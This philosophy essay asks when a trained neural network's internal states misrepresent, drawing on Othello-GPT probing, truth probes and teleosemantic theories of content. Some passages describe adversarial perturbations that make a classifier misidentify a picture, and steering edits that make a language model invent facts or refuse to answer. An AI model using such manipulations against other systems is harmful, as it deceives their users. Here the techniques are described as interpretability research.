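Some theories make it harder to distinguish a false state from a state used badly. Artiga writes in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* that current teleosemantic theories take simple representations to both describe and direct, so the frog's state would mean both *fly there* and *snap there*. He argues that theories which accept this must accept it for all representations. Even so, a state can have several uses. If the agent's wall state also helped it time its jumps, the same accurate description would serve one use well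 and the other badly.

### Labels that are all wrong in the same way

Suppose a volunteer labels thousands of photographs for a birdwatching app but has the names "crow" and "raven" the wrong way round. The app's network learns these labels perfectly. One of its internal states, N, becomes strongly active when the photograph shows a raven and makes the app display "crow".

Every answer the app gives is false, because its makers and users take the word "crow" to mean crow. But training kept N because it responded strongly to the birds labelled "crow", which were ravens, so N is accurate by its training function whenever a raven activates it. N has no deployment function, because it never helps the app display the right name. It would gain one if somebody swapped the two names on the screen, as the car owner relabelled the speedometer.

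The table compares the standards in all four cases. Except for the imaginary app, nobody used these systems in the ways the deployment rows describe. The design rows rest on the assumption that the makers' aim applies to the state behind the output. If Hurshman's argument is right, that assumption is false for most hidden states.

| State | Source of function | Content | Inputs for which a strong state is an error |
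|---|---|---|---|
| Snow state | Design: a classifier that follows snow | *Snow* | A pale floor |
| Snow state | Deployment: counting wolves | *Wolf* | A husky on snow |
| Snow state | Training: 20 chosen photographs | *Snow* or *wolf* | A pale floor if *snow*, a husky on snow if *wolf* |
| Hospital state H | Design: detecting pneumonia | *Pneumonia* | A healthy patient at Mount Sinai |
| Hospital state H | Deployment: ranking patients at Mount Sinai alone | None, since H is strong for all of them | None |
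| Hospital state H | Training: images from both hospitals | *From the group with the high rate* | An Indiana image with a similar token |
| Wall state | Design: collecting the coin | *Coin here* | A bare end wall |
| Wall state | Deployment: finishing levels | *End of the level* | A similar wall halfway along |
| Wall state | Training: coin always at the end | *End wall* or *coin here* | A similar wall halfway along if *end wall*, a bare end wall if *coin here* |
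| Raven state N | Design: naming crows | *Crow* | Every raven |
| Raven state N | Deployment: giving users the right name | None, since N never helps | None |
| Raven state N | Training: swapped labels | *Raven* | A crow in poor light |

### When the proxy predicts better than the target

A proxy can predict the training labels better than the target does. At Mount Sinai, the labelling program marked an image as positive if the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia even as a possibility. If some sign of a cautious radiologist matched these labels more often than the disease did, training would favour a state that followed the sign, just as it favoured one that followed the judges' opinion about blood. More training on the same labels would only strengthen the state, so engineers who want it to follow the disease have to change the labels.

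A proxy can also be better evidence of the target than the signs people use. Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, discusses networks that succeed by using features no human researcher can recognise. His title alludes to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from people around him. Researchers speak of a Clever Hans problem when a network relies on something that won't work beyond its training and test data. In Boge's "actually smart" version, the feature works well on new data, but nobody has a concept for it. ("Proxy" has another sense in his title. A functional concept proxy is a structure in the network that does some of the work a concept does for people.)

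Suppose a faint texture in an X-ray indicates developing pneumonia two days before any radiologist can see the disease. The network gives the image a high score, the radiologist finds nothing, and the hospital records a false alarm. If the patient already has pneumonia, the network was right by the engineers' aim and the label was wrong. Only later facts about the patient could show this, because comparing the network with the radiologist would count its correct answer as an error.

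Good prediction at every hospital wouldn't show that a feature is of this kind. Zech and colleagues mention that doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so a network could learn to look for the tube. Because a tube usually means that someone has already made the diagnosis, the network might do well wherever doctors use such tubes, yet miss untreated patients in an emergency department.

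### Does the network misperceive an altered picture?

An adversarial example is an input altered to make a network give the wrong answer. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner 2020) reproduces a well-known case in which a change too slight for people to see makes a network classify a panda as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. The network seems simply to have misperceived the picture.

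*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) gave another explanation. Let y be 1 for a cat and −1 for a dog, and let f(x) measure some feature of picture x. The feature is useful if y × f(x) is positive on average. It is robust if the average stays positive even after an attacker makes the most damaging change allowed to each picture. Suppose that y × f(x) averages 0.8 for the shape of the ears and 0.3 for a fine texture, and that the attacker can lower either average by 0.5. After the attack, the shape still averages 0.3, but the texture averages −0.2 and so on average indicates the wrong animal. Ordinary training leads the classifier to use both features, because both lower the loss.

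To test this, Ilyas and colleagues altered pictures from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, so that a network misclassified them. They then relabelled each picture with the class the network had mistaken it for. A picture of a dog that the network now classified as a cat was labelled "cat", although a person would still see a dog. They trained new networks on these pictures and tested those networks on unaltered photographs with the correct labels.

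| Training pictures | Correct answers on ordinary photographs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary, with correct labels | 95.3% |
| Altered towards a random class | 63.3% |
| Altered towards a class fixed by the original one | 43.7% |

The new networks were trained on altered pictures whose labels would all seem wrong to a person in the same way. If every dog had the label "cat", for example, a network that learned only the shapes people see would go on to classify ordinary dogs as cats. But the new networks classified 43.7% of ordinary pictures correctly, while guessing would give about 10%. The altered pictures must therefore have contained features that really do go with the classes in their labels.

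Suppose a state T responds to the cat texture and is strong for an altered picture of a dog. On Neander's theory, T probably represents the texture, so it is accurate and the network misuses it. On the consumer theory, T represents a cat, because making the answer "cat" more likely succeeded in training only when the label was "cat". T is therefore false when the picture shows a dog. The experiment doesn't settle what T represents, but it does show that T responds to something that matters in ordinary pictures.

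That idea may still be right about other adversarial examples. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes examples that use such features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one network's weights. If a bug makes T strong, the picture contains neither a cat nor the texture, so T is false on both theories. According to *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021), some such features are entangled with robust features, while others are artefacts of the dataset and independent of robust features.

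Buckner warns against assuming that whatever helps prediction is a real feature of the things in the picture. A lens flare is good evidence of a bright light, but much of its appearance comes from the lens. Some features networks use could be artefacts of their own processing. Others could be real features that people can't see, like the colours some birds see in plumage that looks dull to us. Buckner adds that what counts as an artefact depends on the purpose, since a film director may want the flare. He suggests checking whether very different methods find the same feature, and whether intervening on it has further effects. The intervention has to be on the thing itself, because editing a photograph doesn't change the animal in it, whether the edit alters the texture or paints over the ears.

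He also argues that adversarial images usually have no "ground truth", because people make them only to produce disagreement between humans and networks. This is convincing for nonsense patterns that a computer generated from scratch, but less so for a slightly altered photograph of a dog, since there was a dog in front of the camera. If T represents which animal was there, T is false no matter how strongly the pixels support it.

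### Can a state be wrong every time?

N, the raven state, is always false by the makers' aim and accurate by its training function. Mendelovici (2016), in *Why tracking theories should allow for clean cases of reliable misrepresentation*, argues that a theory of content should allow a state to be wrong in the same way all the time. On her definition, a representation R of a property P reliably misrepresents for an organism if:

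1. R represents P.
2. Whenever the organism uses R to attribute P to something, it is mistaken.
3. These attributions reliably occur in the same kind of circumstances.

If nothing is really coloured, for example, our experiences of colour would meet all three conditions. They would also be useful, stable over generations and firmly connected to the surfaces that cause them, so this would be what Mendelovici calls a clean case.

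Mendelovici first argues that teleosemantics can't allow clean cases, because it takes a state's content from the conditions in which the state was useful. If the environment changes, the state may be false for a while, but further selection will give it a new content that is true. She then argues that this is a defect. Our sense of heaviness helps us tell objects apart, but it also leads people to expect that something hard to lift on Earth will be hard to lift on the Moon. This sense may represent an intrinsic property that objects don't have. Mendelovici thinks evidence should decide such questions, and that a theory of content shouldn't rule out an answer in advance. She also thinks we shouldn't be able to prove that colours exist just from having useful experiences of them.

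Artiga (2013), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Teleosemantics*, had replied to an earlier version of the argument. He points out that teleosemantics allows a state to be false most of the time, like the vervets' eagle call, or throughout an animal's life, like the state of a frog in a laboratory full of pellets. The theory excludes only states that represent one property but were selected because of another. Artiga accepts this exclusion but says it merely restates the theory. He also defends inferring what existed in a creature's past from what the creature represents. Critics of the view that evolution gave us a fear of spiders reason similarly when they object that too few spiders are poisonous.

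Mendelovici answers that a consequence can be unacceptable even if it follows immediately from a theory. That seems right, but her examples need independent evidence that the state represents the property it gets wrong. In the bird app, we have such evidence for the displayed word, because "crow" already has a meaning in English. This may explain why it seems that something in the app is always wrong, even if N is accurate.

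Networks also weaken the first step of her argument. It relies on selection continuing after the environment changes, but many networks stop training before people use them. Suppose an app learns from correct labels, and a state in it comes to represent ravens. People then use the app for twenty years, with its weights unchanged, on an island that has crows but no ravens. The state is strong for every crow, and visitors still find the app useful for spotting large black birds. Judged by the function it got from training, the state is false every time, and no further training corrects its content. On Millikan's theory, though, the state could acquire a new function if people started copying the app because it was useful on the island.

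Mendelovici's example of heaviness suggests that the predictions N leads to could show that it represents crows after all. Suppose the app's network has also learned from text that crows have fan-shaped tails and ravens wedge-shaped ones, and that it predicts a fan-shaped tail whenever N is strong. N would then sort the birds reliably but lead to the mistakes we would expect if it meant *crow*. If training on the text had used N for true statements about crows, N's history would give some support to the content *crow*. If the text had shaped a different state, N could still mean *raven*, and the error would lie in the connection between the two states.

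## Can misrepresentation be shown inside a trained network?

The raven state N was imaginary, so its content and history could be chosen to suit the example. In a real network, researchers have to find such a state and produce evidence that it misrepresents.

To show misrepresentation in a trained network, an experimenter needs a state with a known content, an input for which that content is false, and behaviour that fits the content instead of the facts. A jammed fuel gauge shows the same pattern. Suppose a car's computer sounds a warning when the fuel needle drops to "empty", but the needle jams at "full" and the petrol runs out. The needle's position means *full tank*, the tank is empty, and no warning sounds, just as if the tank were full. The experimenter also has to establish the content independently of the failure. Otherwise someone could reply that the needle's position meant *full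 tank or jammed needle*, which was true.

### Harding's three criteria

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns these demands into experiments. On her account, a pattern of activations represents a property of the input if it meets three criteria:

- **Information.** The pattern carries information about the property.
- **Use.** The network uses that information to perform its task.
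- **Misrepresentation.** The pattern could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property for some input.

She offers these as building blocks that different theories of content can adapt, not as a complete definition.

Researchers test for information with a probe, a small model trained to read the property from the activations. The probe's average loss on new inputs sets a minimum for how much information the activations carry:

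information ≥ uncertainty about the property − average loss of the probe

If half of all messages ask for money, there is one bit of uncertainty about whether a given message does. Suppose a probe predicts this from M, the spam filter's pattern for such requests, with an average loss of 0.2 bits. Then M carries at least 0.8 bits of information about whether a message asks for money, give or take sampling error.

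But a probe can read information that the network never uses. Harding proposes testing for use with an "ablate" intervention. It changes the activations so that probes for the property give less certain results, while probes for other properties give the same results as before. If the network used the information, its output should get worse in a way that fits the property. Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1% of the time. Removing information about whether the subject is singular should bring the two closer to 50% each. If the model switched to "was" instead, the intervention would have disturbed something else.

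Harding's test for misrepresentation is a "correct" intervention, which moves the activations towards the true value of the property. She imagines a language model that wrongly marks "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher who suspects that one of the model's states misrepresents "waltzes" as a verb. If the researcher is right, changing that state until probes classify "waltzes" as a noun should make the model more likely to accept the sentence.

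Both interventions depend on how the later layers use the activations. Nobody can observe this directly, so Harding uses probes as stand-ins for those layers. Ideally, an intervention should change the output of every plausible probe, but researchers can train only a few. They also can't check every other property that the intervention might have disturbed.

### What counts as an improvement?

The "correct" test finds an error when correcting a state improves the output, so it needs a measure of good output. Harding takes this measure from the task, which she stipulates so that her method doesn't have to wait for an account of how models represent the world. An experimenter can then get different verdicts about the same state by changing the measure. For example, the pattern K was strong for the answer that blood in the veins is blue. If the experimenter scores answers against an encyclopedia,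 weakening K for "blue" improves the output, so K comes out false. The same change makes the output worse if the score is the approval of judges who share the misconception.

Training a probe involves a similar choice. Suppose researchers use correct labels to train one to read a bird's species from N. It learns that a strong N goes with ravens, and reports "raven" for each of them. It would do so even if N meant *crow* and was wrong every time, because a probe gives each state the label that usually accompanies it. Probes can therefore reveal occasional errors but not constant ones. Landau and Keren (2026) make a related point in *The Concept of Representation in ML* about measurements of how similarly different models organise their activations. These measurements rely on covariance, which can't distinguish accurate representation from error or noise, so the paper appeals to function to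 make that distinction.

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, accepts conditions much like Harding's for information and use but leaves out misrepresentation. He argues that accurate representations too often lead to failure and inaccurate ones to success. Someone who holds an accurate map of Toronto the wrong way round will reliably get lost, while someone whose map is wrong about everything except the highways will do well by staying on them.

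These examples count against relying on the "correct" test alone. The upside-down map has no error to correct, and correcting the side streets on the other map wouldn't improve any journey along the highways. But the examples don't show that something can represent without being capable of error. Yetman calls the side streets on the map incorrect, although the driver never suffers for it, so he too needs a standard that the map fails to meet. In a revised version of her paper, Harding says misrepresentation is only one source of failure. She also notes that followers of Neander will usually find no misrepresentation when a network's surroundings have changed but nothing in it has malfunctioned.

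### Reading a board from a list of moves

The best-known experiments of this kind use the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a network, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in a game of Othello from the moves so far, given as a list of squares such as E6 or C4. It received neither the rules nor a picture of the board, and it wasn't trained to win. One version learned from 20 million computer-generated games of random legal moves, and another from about 110,000 championship games.

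The version trained on random games gave an illegal move as its top prediction 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship version and 93.29% for an untrained network. To check that it hadn't just memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another version without games that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. That version still made illegal predictions just 0.02% of the time on games that included this opening.

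They then trained probes to read from the activations whether each tile was black, white or empty. The table gives the share of tiles that the probes got wrong at the best layer of each network.

| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

A linear probe only adds up weighted activations, while a nonlinear probe can do further computation of its own. As Nanda points out in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, a powerful enough probe could extract the list of moves from the activations and work out the board from scratch, so the board might be represented only in the probe and not in the network. Nonlinear probes did badly on the untrained network, which is somewhat reassuring, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still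 raises this worry about the original experiment.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, trained linear probes to read each tile as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player about to move. They reached 99.6% accuracy with these labels, but never more than 75% with linear probes for black and white. The network encodes colours relative to whose turn it is, which makes sense because the same rule then covers both players' moves.

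The choice of probe changes how many mistakes the network appears to make. The probe for black and white has a 25% error rate, or 16 wrong tiles per board, while the probe for "mine" and "yours" has a 0.4% error rate, or about one wrong tile in every four boards. *Use and usability* (2026), a paper on concepts of representation in several sciences, describes an account on which misrepresentations are the mistakes that the best decoder of a given format would make. On that account, with linear decoding as the format, Othello-GPT would misrepresent a quarter of the board if researchers ask about black and white, but hardly any of it if they ask about "mine" and "yours". It is more plausible that most of the 16 mistakes are errors in the probe rather than in the network.

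An accurate linear probe doesn't show that the network uses the information the probe finds. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that linear probes succeed even on an Othello-GPT with only one layer. After that layer, only the final step, which turns activations into predictions, could use the board information.

### Editing the board

To find out whether the network uses the encoded board, Li and colleagues changed the encoding. If E6 held a white disc, for example, they adjusted the network's activations by gradient descent, without changing its weights, until the probe classified E6 as black. They then compared the network's predictions with the moves that would be legal if E6 were black. If there were ten such moves, they took the network's ten most probable predictions and counted the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing from them.

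Across 1,000 positions that legal play can reach, the edits reduced the average number of errors in the network's predictions from 2.68 to 0.12. Errors were judged against the altered boards. For another 1,000 boards that no legal game could produce, the edits reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06. Those boards can't have appeared in training, so the network seems to combine what it encodes about separate tiles.

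Editing one layer was not enough, however, because the next layer tended to restore the original disc, so the researchers repeated the change at each layer up to the last. The later layers still have access to the moves so far, so they may just be computing the disc again, although the restoration looks a little like the ability to detect errors that Bickhard demands. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) similarly explains that several layers build the encoded board gradually while other layers are already using it, so a researcher may be able to read the board at one layer but have to edit it at several.

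Nanda and colleagues got the same effect with a simpler method. They added the direction their probe used for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the activations at every layer. Changing a disc's owner left an average of 0.10 errors, and erasing a disc left 0.02. Such edits come close to meeting Harding's test for use, although neither team checked that every other property stayed the same.

The network doesn't always need the whole board to predict legal moves. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes a procedure in which the network first updates its internal board and then works out the legal moves from it. But Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, the correct moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board. Late in the game, most of the few empty squares may be legal moves, so a shortcut could be enough. Edits to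 the internal board still worked in these positions, with an average of 0.112 errors. A mistaken tile might therefore affect some predictions but not others.

### Is the edited state false?

After the edit, the activations encode a black disc on E6, although the moves so far put a white disc there. The network then predicts moves that are legal only if the disc is black. This is the same pattern as the jammed needle. Whether the state misrepresents depends on what determines its content.

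| Source of content | Content of the edited state | Is it false? |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation alone | *E6 is black, or someone has edited the activations* | No |
| Design, if makers must know about the part | None, since nobody planned the state | No |
| Deployment, to continue the actual game | *E6 is black* | Yes |
| Deployment, to respond to the experimenters' board | *E6 is black on the experimenters' board* | No |
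| Training, judged by what made predictions succeed | *E6 is black* | Yes |
| Training, judged by what the state responds to | *The moves so far leave E6 black* | Yes |

Li and colleagues built the network to study it, and during the edits they wanted it to follow the altered board. The state was correct relative to that purpose. The case resembles the garage owner's gauge that always reads "full", except that the researchers' purpose concerns the state itself.

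The state's function in training makes it clearer that the edited state misrepresents. During training, this state helped lower the loss when the disc on E6 was black, because that was when the moves it favoured were legal. The two versions of the theory disagree about the frog, but both imply that the edited state is false, because the moves and the rules of Othello determine the disc's colour. For the same reason, the edited state is false whether it represents the text or the world behind it.

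Training produced the separate parts of this set of activations, including the one for a black disc on E6. Someone might object that it never produced the whole set, especially for a board that legal play can't reach, but a new sentence can also be false as long as its words already have meanings.

Still, the edits resemble pushing a fuel gauge's needle to "full" with a finger. The false reading shows that the gauge *can* misrepresent, as Harding's third criterion requires, but not that it ever does so by itself.

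The version of Othello-GPT trained on championship games would be a good place to look for errors that no experimenter introduced. In 1,000 predictions, it should produce about 52 illegal moves. For each one, an experimenter could use probes to read the network's board state, correct any wrong tiles, and see whether the top prediction became legal. If correcting a tile repaired 30 of the 52 and similar edits to other tiles did not, a false state probably caused the illegal move in those 30 cases. The rest might come from accurate states that later layers processed incorrectly. The probes' error rate couldn't show whether the network's board state was false, because some of the errors come from the probes misreading that state.

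### One list of moves, two boards

*MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) suggests another way for an error to arise without an edit. It describes networks trained on ordinary Othello and on variants with different rules. In one variant, a player who traps a line of discs changes the colour of only the two at its ends, so the middle disc in a line of three keeps its colour. As in the earlier work, linear probes could read the boards across the variants, and edits changed the predictions. In a network trained on two games, a probe for one game could be used to edit the other's board almost as effectively as that game's own probe.

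Many lists of moves are legal in both games but lead to different boards. For such a list, the best prediction combines the two games according to how likely each is:

probability of a move = (chance of game A × share of A's legal moves) + (chance of game B × share of B's legal moves)

A move's share in each game is 1 divided by the number of legal moves, or 0 if the move is illegal. If there is a 0.7 chance that the game is ordinary Othello, and ten moves are legal in it, a move that is legal only in that game should get a probability of 0.07.

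Suppose the network encodes the middle disc as white, as the ordinary rules imply, but the program that generated the game was using the variant, so the disc is black. The network predicts moves as if the disc were white, and some of those moves are illegal. Nobody has interfered with the network, yet its state appears to be false.

The network receives the same list of moves in either case, so its activations are also the same, and they would have been accurate if the program had been playing ordinary Othello. The two ways of reading a training function agree when there is only one set of rules, but here they give different results. The state is false if its content is *this disc is white*, but if its content is *under ordinary rules, these moves leave this disc white*, it is true whichever game the program was playing.

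The network might also encode probabilities, such as a 70% chance that a disc is white, which needn't be a mistake if the disc turns out to be black. Chawla and colleagues found that where the rules of two games conflict, the network's encodings diverge in proportion to how probable a conflict is at that place on the board. But when the games were very different, the network settled on one of them early. Settling on the wrong game is the better candidate for misrepresentation, because the predictions then don't allow for the other board. Chawla and colleagues could also steer a network towards either set of rules for an ambiguous list, so an experimenter could test whether switching it to the right game corrected the illegal predictions.

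### Familiar names and invented answers

Language models make errors even when no one has edited the models. They sometimes invent an answer when they could have said they didn't know, and researchers have traced part of the mechanism.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic researchers studied features in the model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features are recurring patterns of activity, which the researchers label by what makes them strong. Some features are active by default and push the model towards declining to answer. Others become strong for well-known names and suppress the first group. The model answers "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declines to answer about Michael Batkin, a made-up name. When the researchers artificially strengthened the second group, the model named a sport for Batkin too.

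The edit resembles the one in Othello-GPT, but the model also made a similar mistake without being edited. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named a famous one that he hadn't written. The researchers suggested that his name was familiar enough to suppress the refusal, although the model couldn't recall a specific paper of his.

Whether the feature misrepresented the model's own knowledge depends on what the feature means. If it means *the answer to this question is available*, it was false. If it means *this is a familiar name*, it was true, since Karpathy's name is familiar, and the mistake was treating a familiar name as enough for an answer. Teleosemantic theories differ on which meaning it has, much as they do over the frog. The feature responds to familiar names, but suppressing a refusal leads to a good answer only if the model can supply one.

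In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando and colleagues report similar features in other models. They located directions in the activations that distinguish names a model can recall facts about from names it can't. Strengthening these directions could make a chat model refuse questions about people it knew of, or invent facts about people it didn't. They had found the directions with tools trained on the model before it was fine-tuned for chat, so they suggested that fine-tuning had repurposed an existing mechanism.

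If so, fine-tuning made name recognition control whether the model answered. In pre-training, the same recognition may have helped the model predict the facts that followed a name in a text. A feature that was accurate by the pre-training standard, because the name was familiar, could therefore be false by the fine-tuning standard. To show that the fine-tuning standard applies, researchers would need evidence that fine-tuning strengthened or preserved the feature because it led to better decisions about when to answer. The steering experiments show only that the feature now affects those decisions.

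### Probes for truth

Other researchers look for a state inside a model that represents whether a statement is true. If they found one, they could check whether the model ever represents a false statement as true. As Yetman reports, Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann trained probes on the activations of a LLaMA model as it processed true and false statements from six datasets. The probes classified between 72.2% and 97.3% of the statements correctly, but their accuracy fell sharply on negated versions of the statements, in some cases below chance.

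Accuracy below chance is more informative than accuracy at chance. Suppose a probe has learned to detect whether the words in a statement usually occur together. It labels "Paris is the capital of France" true and "Rome is the capital of France" false. The same words occur together in the negated statements, so it wrongly labels "Paris is not the capital of France" true and "Rome is not the capital of France" false. A probe that scored 90% on the original statements could then score about 10% on the negated ones. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that their probes had probably found a feature that correlated with truth in the training statements but not more generally.

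Yetman thinks this worry is legitimate but doesn't justify abandoning probes. A successful probe at least shows that the activations carry information connected with truth, even if indirectly. Similarly, cells in an early visual area of the brain respond to patterns on the retina, and the brain still uses them to find objects.

That may be enough to show that a model carries information, but it isn't enough to show that one of its states is wrong. Suppose a state represents which words usually occur together, but a researcher has labelled it "truth". If the state is strong for "Paris is not the capital of France", the researcher will record a misrepresentation, even though the state is accurate about which words occur together.

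In *Truth is Universal* (2024), Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler later trained probes on ordinary and negated statements together. They found one direction in the activations that separates true from false statements in both groups, and another whose relation to truth reverses under negation. A probe trained only on ordinary statements can mix the two directions, which would explain the earlier failure.

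This makes it more credible that models carry information about truth in a general form. It doesn't rule out every proxy for truth, because most true statements in such datasets are also widely accepted. A better test would use popular misconceptions, such as the one about blue blood, which are widely accepted but false. Even if the direction followed the truth in those cases, researchers would need to alter it and find a suitable change in the model's answers to show that the model used it. They would also need a reason to think the state was *supposed* to follow the truth.

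### Why did training keep the state?

Editing a state in a trained network shows what the state does there. Showing that the state misrepresents something also requires a standard of correctness, which editing can't provide. The leftover weight in the spam filter, for example, would pass a test of whether the network uses it, although it has no training function. If training sets the standard, evidence for that standard has to come from the training process.

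Li and colleagues' probes did much worse on an untrained network than on the trained one, so training, rather than the random starting weights, must have produced most of what they read in the trained network. The comparison does not show whether training kept the encoded board because it helped predict moves or whether some of it was a by-product.

In the experiment on modular addition, a network first memorised its examples and then acquired a general method. The researchers identified the components that the general method relied on in the finished network, then removed the same components from copies saved throughout training. For a long stretch after the network had memorised its examples, its scores hardly changed, but removing the components from successive copies did more and more damage to the answers on the training examples. The general method was therefore contributing to low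 loss well before it improved the answers to new problems.

This is close to the evidence needed to establish a training function, since it connects a mechanism's growth with its effect on the loss. But a penalty on large weights also favoured replacing memorisation with the general method. We can't tell from the saved copies alone how much the mechanism survived because of the penalty and how much because it produced better answers.

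Researchers could test saved copies of Othello-GPT in the same way. Changing the game would be a more direct test. If any empty square next to a disc of either colour were a legal move, discs would still change colour, but their colours would no longer help predict legal moves. If a network trained on this game encoded which squares were occupied but not the colours of the discs, that would be good evidence that training on ordinary Othello keeps the encoding of colour because it helps predict legal moves. If the colours were just as easy to read from the network as before, the encoding of colour might be a by-product in ordinary Othello-GPT too. The edits would then have shown that the network uses this encoding, but not that it acquired it for that use.

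## Would an identical network without the history misrepresent too?

If a random number generator had happened to produce Othello-GPT's weights without any training, edits to the network's encoded board would have had the same effects. But if training supplies the standard for error, the edited state is false only in the trained network, because the random one has no standard that the state could fail to meet.

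### Swampman and the two-weight filter

The philosopher Donald Davidson described a similar case in 1987. By chance, a creature that matches Davidson atom for atom appears in a swamp. Swampman, as philosophers call him, walks and talks as Davidson would, but he has no ancestors and has never learned anything. If functions come only from selection or learning, nothing in his head has a function, and teleosemantics implies that his states don't represent anything.

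Papineau (2022), in *Swampman, teleosemantics and kind essences*, defends this conclusion but admits that it seems odd. Perhaps a duplicate of Papineau couldn't think about his wife, whom it has never met, but one would expect it to notice that the swamp water is wet. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* mentions an informal survey of naturalistic philosophers, in which this problem was their main reason for not accepting teleosemantics.

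A small enough swamp network is easy to make. Suppose the two-weight spam filter stores each weight to one decimal place, between −1 and 1. Each weight then has 21 possible values, so there are 441 possible pairs. Training on a single message took the filter from (0, 0) to (0.5, 0.5), and a program that draws pairs at random will produce that pair about once in 441 attempts. For a model with a billion weights, each with 65,536 possible values, the chance of a match is one in a number with about 4.8 billion digits, so a large swamp network is as unrealistic as Swampman.

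Whether the matching pair has a relevant history depends on why it was kept. If the program draws pairs until it finds one with zero loss, it has selected that pair for its effects, so a historical theorist can say that the result has a function. If somebody keeps the pair because it matches the trained filter, it is an indirect copy of that filter. If nobody checked the pair, it has no relevant history. Suppose the user's sister sends an urgent message asking for money, and both the trained filter and this unchecked random one output 1, for spam. On a historical theory, only the trained filter has made a mistake.

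### Copies, edits, merges and shortcuts

Few working networks lack a history, but many have a complicated one. A company may train one model and run thousands of copies of it. These copies easily meet Millikan's copying condition. They exist because the original worked, so M, the pattern for requests for money, inherits its function in each of them.

Copying also preserves things that have no function. Papineau points out that copies of *Moby Dick* share their features simply because they come from one original, and that members of a species also share many features that selection didn't favour. The weight of 0.7 that training never touched will appear in every copy of its filter without gaining a function. But copying can give a whole filter a function. If a company notices that the random filter blocks spam and copies it for that reason, the copies have a function that the first one lacked.

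When someone edits weights by hand, whether the edit creates a new function depends on why they made it. Suppose a fault has set a trained weight to zero and an engineer types the old value back in. She is copying what training produced, so the weight has its old function. If she instead adjusts the weights so that M also responds to requests for gift cards, M gains an additional function, which comes from her. Shea counts intentional design as a source of functions, though he sets it aside when explaining where content originally comes from. If she makes a typing error and M starts responding to recipes, the edit confers no function. M keeps its old function, so it misrepresents when it responds to a recipe.

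Engineers sometimes merge two models by averaging their weights. Training on the single message produced weights of (0.5, 0.5) from one starting point and (0.8, 0.2) from another. Their average, (0.65, 0.35), also gives the right output, although neither training run ended with either number. If engineers keep averaging models because the merged models have worked, the merged filter can get a function from the method under Millikan's derivation condition, which Papineau also accepts. Each merged weight also descends from two weights that did the same job.

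The parts of larger networks may not line up so well. Suppose two filters each have two hidden units between the inputs and the output. In filter A, the first unit responds to requests for money and the second to the word "urgent". In filter B, it is the other way round. Each filter's output uses only its money unit, so both give the right answers to the two training messages from the earlier example:

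| Message | Target | Filter A | Filter B | Average of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for money and says "urgent" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Says "urgent" only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

In the merged filter, both units respond equally to money and urgency. Each descends from one unit that tracked money and another that tracked urgency, and nothing in the copying condition favours either parent, so neither unit seems to have inherited a definite function. If engineers then tested several merged filters and kept the best, that selection could give the units new functions.

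For these two messages, we can also skip training and solve the equations w1 + w2 = 1 and w2 = 0. The solution is (1, 0), which gradient descent approached over a hundred rounds. No earlier version of the solved weights did anything, so they weren't retained for anything they had done. On a strict view of selection, they have no training function. They may still have a derived function, since people use this method because it produces weights that fit the data.

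If selection doesn't require rivals, there is less reason to treat the two methods differently, since both set the weights to whatever values make the outputs right. The remaining difference is that gradient descent keeps correcting the weights after they have begun to affect the output.

### Is the duplicate irrelevant?

Papineau accepts that Swampman represents nothing and denies that this is an objection to his theory. He compares Swampman to Hilary Putnam's imaginary liquid XYZ, which looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. XYZ would be fake water, and its possibility doesn't refute chemistry. Swampman has the signs by which we recognise representation but lacks the history of selection that, according to Papineau, underlies them in every real case. Millikan and Neander had given similar replies in the 1990s.

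Peter Schulte objected that water's composition explains why it boils and freezes as it does, whereas a state's past doesn't seem to explain what the state does now, since Swampman's states do the same things without that past. Papineau answered that the essence of a kind is whatever explains why the same features occur together in its members, and that this can be a shared type of history. For example, swallows, bats and dragonflies all have acute senses, large beaks or mouths and the ability to swoop because selection favoured catching insects in the air.

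He thinks animal representation is one such kind. Systems that represent distant things also tend to recognise them under varying conditions, use intermediate representations and adjust through conditioning. These systems evolved separately many times, and similar pressures explain why the features occur together.

This defence is less secure for networks. Papineau concludes that something is a representational system if and only if natural selection shaped it to help animals fit their behaviour to their circumstances. On a strict reading, this excludes both a trained network and its random duplicate. But he allows selection among connections in the brain as a possible source of functions, so he could perhaps allow training too.

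But the defence also relies on Swampman being imaginary. Papineau says that if many such creatures existed, selection couldn't have turned out to be what all representers share. Engineers can already generate duplicates of tiny filters at random and compute others directly. If they learned to produce large models without selection, a history of selection would no longer explain why working networks resemble one another.

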